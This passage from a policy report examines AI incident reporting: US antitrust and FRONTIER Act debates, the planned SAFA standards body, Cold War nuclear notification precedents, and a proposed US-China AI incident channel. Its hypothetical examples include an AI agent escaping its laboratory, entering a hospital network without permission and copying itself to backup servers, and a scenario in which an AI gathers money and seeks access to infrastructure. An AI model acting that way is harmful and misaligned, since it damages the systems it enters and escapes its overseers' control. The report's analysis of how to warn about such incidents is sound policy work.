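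The two men may have had different activities in mind. If laboratory A tells laboratory B how to repair a filter, customers get a safer product and can still choose between the two. If A and B agree to delay their next models by six months, customers wait longer for both, and a court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output whatever its purpose. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Lehane's argument is convincing for technical warnings but much less convincing for an agreement to delay models.

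The Banks-Schiff bill may let companies share information or agree to delay or limit AI in certain ways, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The bill would limit how companies use the information, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the security risks. Congress could reduce the dispute by treating the two activities separately, with a simple exemption for technical warnings and case-by-case approval for any agreement to delay a product.

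A list of accounts suspected of adversarial distillation is a warning, but if three leading developers all refuse to serve the same customer, the refusal may look like a boycott. Meserole said clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

#### The defence bill

Reports differ on whether the exemption became part of the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it almost every year. NDTV Profit's September story cited an unnamed person who said it had. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote that senators had secured the exemption in the bill earlier in the year, although the headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, says only that they tried.

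Even if the September reports were right about the exemption, it is not yet law. By mid-October, the full House had passed one version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A clause in one version can disappear when the two chambers agree on a final bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December lawmakers were still circulating new provisions on chip exports for the final text.

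### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has also considered replacing the state reporting laws with a national one. In June 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Lau and colleagues report that it would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

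A daily penalty can raise the expected cost of hiding an incident. In the earlier example, a single $1 million fine with a 20% chance of discovery added $200,000 to that cost. If the fine were $1 million a day and regulators had the same chance of discovering the incident after 60 days, the total could reach $60 million and add $12 million.

The draft would also have placed a three-year block on state laws about AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office said instead that the draft would "federalize" them.

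In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The lack of a whistleblower channel would weaken the reporting duty, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows of an incident.

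By December 2026, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one and would require reports of more kinds of safety incidents. Developers would face new disclosure and audit requirements when they use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

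If the federal law overrode only weaker state laws, its deadline would become a minimum standard. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if Congress chose 15 days. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, which Obernolte's supporters wanted to avoid.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so Trahan will probably have a better chance with a new bill.

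### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

While Congress debates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to write common rules themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

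The companies had first wanted the government to take part. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body backed by the American government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 says in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

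SAFA would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and support outside tests of models before release. It would also spell out what developers' existing safety promises require of them. 李 reports that the planners had not decided on the membership rules, whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some planners thought had too few resources.

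A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, or may define the term more narrowly than its rivals do. If SAFA set a common definition and an accredited auditor checked the records, a report of no incidents would mean much the same at each company.

The weakness is that the companies would control the standard. Three developers choosing a test together may have the same reason to make it lenient as the single developer in the earlier example. Auditors could also hesitate to fail a company that helps decide whether they keep their accreditation. Outside scientists on SAFA's board would help only if they could set standards the members disliked.

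Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies' model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed authority, SAFA, would lack much of FINRA's power, because a developer that disliked its rules could leave. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business, and a government agency supervises FINRA's work.

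SAFA's planners do not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of openly released models in the first round, although a model that became capable enough could fall under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will shut such competitors out of writing the rules, a concern similar to Ferguson's objection to an antitrust exemption. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

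As of December 2026, SAFA is still a plan. It would create a private body to set rules, alongside the existing Frontier Model Forum, which passes on warnings. Neither offers a way to warn a Chinese laboratory. In September, the United States and China announced a separate government channel for AI incidents.

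## Warnings between rival states

The plan for an American-Chinese channel follows decades of similar arrangements for nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to hear about the other's accidents, because an accident could have started a war, but neither wanted to explain how its weapons worked.

### Nuclear weapons and reactors

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about them. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States would have been safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. But an explanation might have revealed something about American warheads or helped someone defeat the locks.

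In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, which was possible because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. When China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the United States reportedly refused. By then the locks were more complex and more closely tied to warhead design. The Soviet Union could keep using what it had learned even if relations with the United States worsened.

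The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. It requires each to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They must also report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if these could create such a risk. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards "as it deems necessary", so it did not have to describe them.

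The agreement has no expiry date and outlasted the worst years of the later Cold War, but each government decides for itself when an incident is serious enough to report. In November 1979, test data caused American warning computers to show a large Soviet attack, and officers recognised the mistake within minutes. After the story reached the press, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger.

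#### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to report any accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The report covers the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, the quantity released, and the weather that will affect its spread. The reporting country may mark information as confidential. The convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five main nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

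The convention is still in force, and Ukraine has continued to report on its reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency during the war with Russia. The convention's weakness showed in 2017, when stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium and no country reported a release. Scientists later traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident at its nuclear plant there. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the country responsible could have argued that it had no duty to report the release.

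#### Two kinds of centre

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year in Washington and Moscow. The centers exchange standard messages, mostly notices that arms control agreements require, and leave crisis negotiations to others. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and the impact area, but not the purpose of the test.

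These centres have kept operating even when relations were very bad. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, Russia used the centres to warn the United States.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a scientific rocket rising from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to create a joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Officers from both countries would have worked there together, sharing data from their warning systems. Each side would have supplied processed information, such as the time and direction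 of a launch, and kept its raw sensor data to itself.

The two countries had already run a temporary version in Colorado, in case computers failed at the start of 2000. But they could not agree on taxes and legal liability for the Moscow centre, and as relations worsened they had less reason to settle these questions.

The arrangements that lasted required only short messages, often about things the other side could detect. The recipient of a launch notice can see the missile on radar, so it can easily catch a false notice. But the target of an intrusion by an AI system may not be able to tell who sent the system or why. Governments also control their own missiles, while private companies run most advanced AI systems, so a government may not know it has something to report.

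### AI safety research that rivals could share

States can also cooperate before anything goes wrong, by working together on methods that make AI systems safer. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether rivals could do this without harming themselves. They list four risks:

- the research may make AI systems everywhere more capable of doing harm;
- it may help the rival catch up or pull ahead;
- it may expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers study to estimate the danger of cyberattacks;
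- it may give the rival an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then applied these risks to four areas of research and judged the first two in the table more suitable than the others.

| Area | Why cooperation could be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a developer used | It mostly confirms claims that a party has already made | Inspectors may learn about chips or security, and a hidden backdoor could let a cheat pass |
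| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | Some testing software contains nothing secret | A rival could use the same computers to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations, which measure what a model can do | Tests for bias or false statements reveal few secrets | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may also help a rival improve its own |

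These are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each area. An area could look safe partly because the parties would exchange very little. The researchers also found exceptions within each area. For instance, mathematical checks on a model may uncover abilities its developer did not know about, so some verification work could help a rival. The researchers suggest developing verification tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

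Two governments that set up an incident channel need to work on a common definition of an incident. They can exchange warnings without one, but each may then think the other is hiding events that it merely classifies differently.

### What the United States and China have announced

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on AI chips. This omission kept the countries' most difficult technology dispute from blocking the talks.

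Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House said they had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed both, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American account uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said China's one-page statement gave few details.

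Bessent gave a fuller account of American plans on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the channel would let each country alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging these practices falls partly in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. A list of the steps in a good test would reveal little, but methods for getting a model to show its most dangerous abilities could help a rival.

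The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

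| Subject | What the US has said | What China has said | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both agreed to set one up for serious incidents | Both agreed to set one up | Neither had announced that it was open |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The next exchange would take place by November | The next round would take place in November | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but reports do not describe a separate session |
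| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it | Its September summary did not mention it | Planned by one side |
| Military decisions | Humans must always be involved | AI must remain under human control | A stated principle, with no published rules |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said he and Xi would create them | It pledged more cooperation on AI | No published content |

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports China's position on military decisions and quotes Xinhua's broader wording about human control of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports China's pledge to cooperate more.

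Neither government has publicly said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that all three questions were open two days before the Shenzhen meeting, and reports of the meeting did not answer them. The governments may have settled some of them in private, but the companies that would supply the information would still need to know what to report.

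### What would count as an incident

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at a consulting firm, told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

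Under Triolo's threshold, each country would have to report an agent that read a few private files and did no damage, while under Chan's it could wait until somebody was hurt. The lower threshold would give the recipient more time to act, but it would also produce more alerts, each revealing a failure at one of the sender's companies. If the governments chose the higher threshold, they might hardly ever use the channel, and their staff would have little practice when a serious case occurred.

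A channel could have both thresholds, with routine notices going to technical staff and grave ones to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has reason to report an accident, since the other side might mistake it for an attack. It will not report its own attack, but it might report one by criminals or a third country. In a hypothetical scenario published in Lawfare, China notices that an AI system built in another country has begun to gather money on stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure, and calls Washington for help.

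### What companies tell their governments

A government can pass on only the incidents it knows about. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese AI companies do not currently give their governments the information an AI safety channel would need.

In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September sets no deadlines and does not require reports to regulators. A new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for companies to report incidents, but it cannot compel them to report. Lee and Hedlin add that the main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's.

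State laws fill part of the gap, but California's would probably not cover a break-in that injured nobody. Triolo thought a similar case was the most likely to call for an alert.

China's problem is different because its government has wide powers over technology companies but divides the supervision of AI among several ministries and agencies. Some of them lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records. Lee and Hedlin therefore want China to bring authority and expertise together, and the United States to make testing compulsory and set standards for outside auditors.

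These reforms could take years, but a channel could help before then. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare incident even though no treaty required it to. An American company that discovered a similar intrusion in China might want Washington to explain to Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. But the company would be admitting a failure to both governments and might face lawsuits in both countries.

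A company would also worry that if it tells Washington how its agent escaped, Washington may pass the details on to a country whose firms compete with it. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. One solution would be to put the company's technical details under originator control, which would require the company's consent before Washington shared them. So that the company could not block an urgent alert, the rule could always let the government send a basic warning that doesn't name the company.

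### Doubts about a rival's motives

Some observers doubt that China wants anything from the talks except time. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen says that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". China also has reasons to be suspicious. A new American restriction on its access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

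Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than September's modest results. According to VOA, he said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A state that expects to win the race soon has less reason to value later warnings.

But suspicion is less of an obstacle to agreements on accident warnings than to most others. The United States would warn China about an escaped agent mainly to prevent China from retaliating, and it could want this even if it distrusted Xi's intentions. Suspicion does matter when one side asks the other for information. China might ask for details of how an agent escaped in order to repair a hospital's computers, to learn how an American laboratory builds its systems, or both.

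Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take some encouragement from the US-China military talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Politics can still interrupt regular meetings. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

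An alert channel could be more robust if it did not depend on meetings. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers send standard messages at all hours, and their staff do not need a minister's permission to receive one. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a similar light but formal mechanism for notifying the other side of incidents and sharing information about them.

### One alert, detail by detail

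Suppose an American laboratory discovers that an agent it was testing has broken into the network of a Chinese hospital. It tells the American government, which decides to warn China. The agent might have entered any of 3,000 hospital networks, and Chinese specialists can inspect 150 a day. The table shows what the specialists could do as the United States added each detail.

| Detail added | What China can do with it | What it reveals |
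|---|---|---|
| An American AI agent has entered a hospital network by accident | Inspect all 3,000 networks in 20 days | An American laboratory lost control of a system |
| The province, which has 150 hospital networks | Finish the inspection in one day | The laboratory has some record of where the agent went |
| The internet addresses from which the agent connects | Block them at once and search every hospital's logs for them | Some of the computers that the laboratory uses |
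| The software flaw that let it in | Close the same hole elsewhere | A flaw that Chinese spies could use before others repair it |
| How the agent found the flaw and what else it can do | Judge where else to look for it | How far the laboratory's research has got |

The first line alone is almost useless because the agent could do a great deal in 20 days. The first three lines together may be enough to stop it, and they reveal little about how the model works. It is harder to decide whether to share the fourth line, which describes the flaw. If the United States withholds it, other hospitals remain exposed, including American ones that use the same software. The United States could follow coordinated disclosure and tell China about the flaw when a repair is ready, but it might need to give China a temporary precaution in the meantime.

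The United States can often replace the fifth line with an instruction. If the agent can copy itself to backup servers, the instruction can be for the hospital to disconnect and check those servers, with no explanation of how the agent learned to do this. China might still guess the ability from the instruction, but it would not learn the method.

China also has to decide whether the intrusion was really an accident. A bare apology is cheap talk, since an attacker could send one too. Suppose Chinese officials have already found the intrusion and put the chance that it is deliberate at 60%. They think the United States would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and would send a false apology after 20% of attacks. An apology then lowers their estimate to

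$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.20}{0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.40 \times 0.80} = 27\%.$$

If the warning also contains the agent's addresses, an attacker would lose its access by sending it. If an attacker would do this only 5% of the time, the estimate falls to 9%. The addresses both help China stop the agent and make the warning more believable.

The channel also affects what Chinese officials conclude when no warning arrives. On the same figures, they raise their estimate of a deliberate attack from 60% to 86%. But the American government may have said nothing because the laboratory never told it. If it hears about and reports only 30% of accidents, and Chinese officials know this, they raise their estimate only to 63%. The danger is that China will greatly overestimate how much the American government knows about its companies. Before the channel opens, each government should therefore tell the other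 which incidents its companies have to report at home, and how quickly.

The recipient's reply can expose secrets too. If China names the hospital, describes the damage and lists the software it runs, the United States learns where Chinese networks are weak. The two governments could agree in advance that a reply need only confirm receipt, say whether the intrusion has stopped, and ask for any further help.
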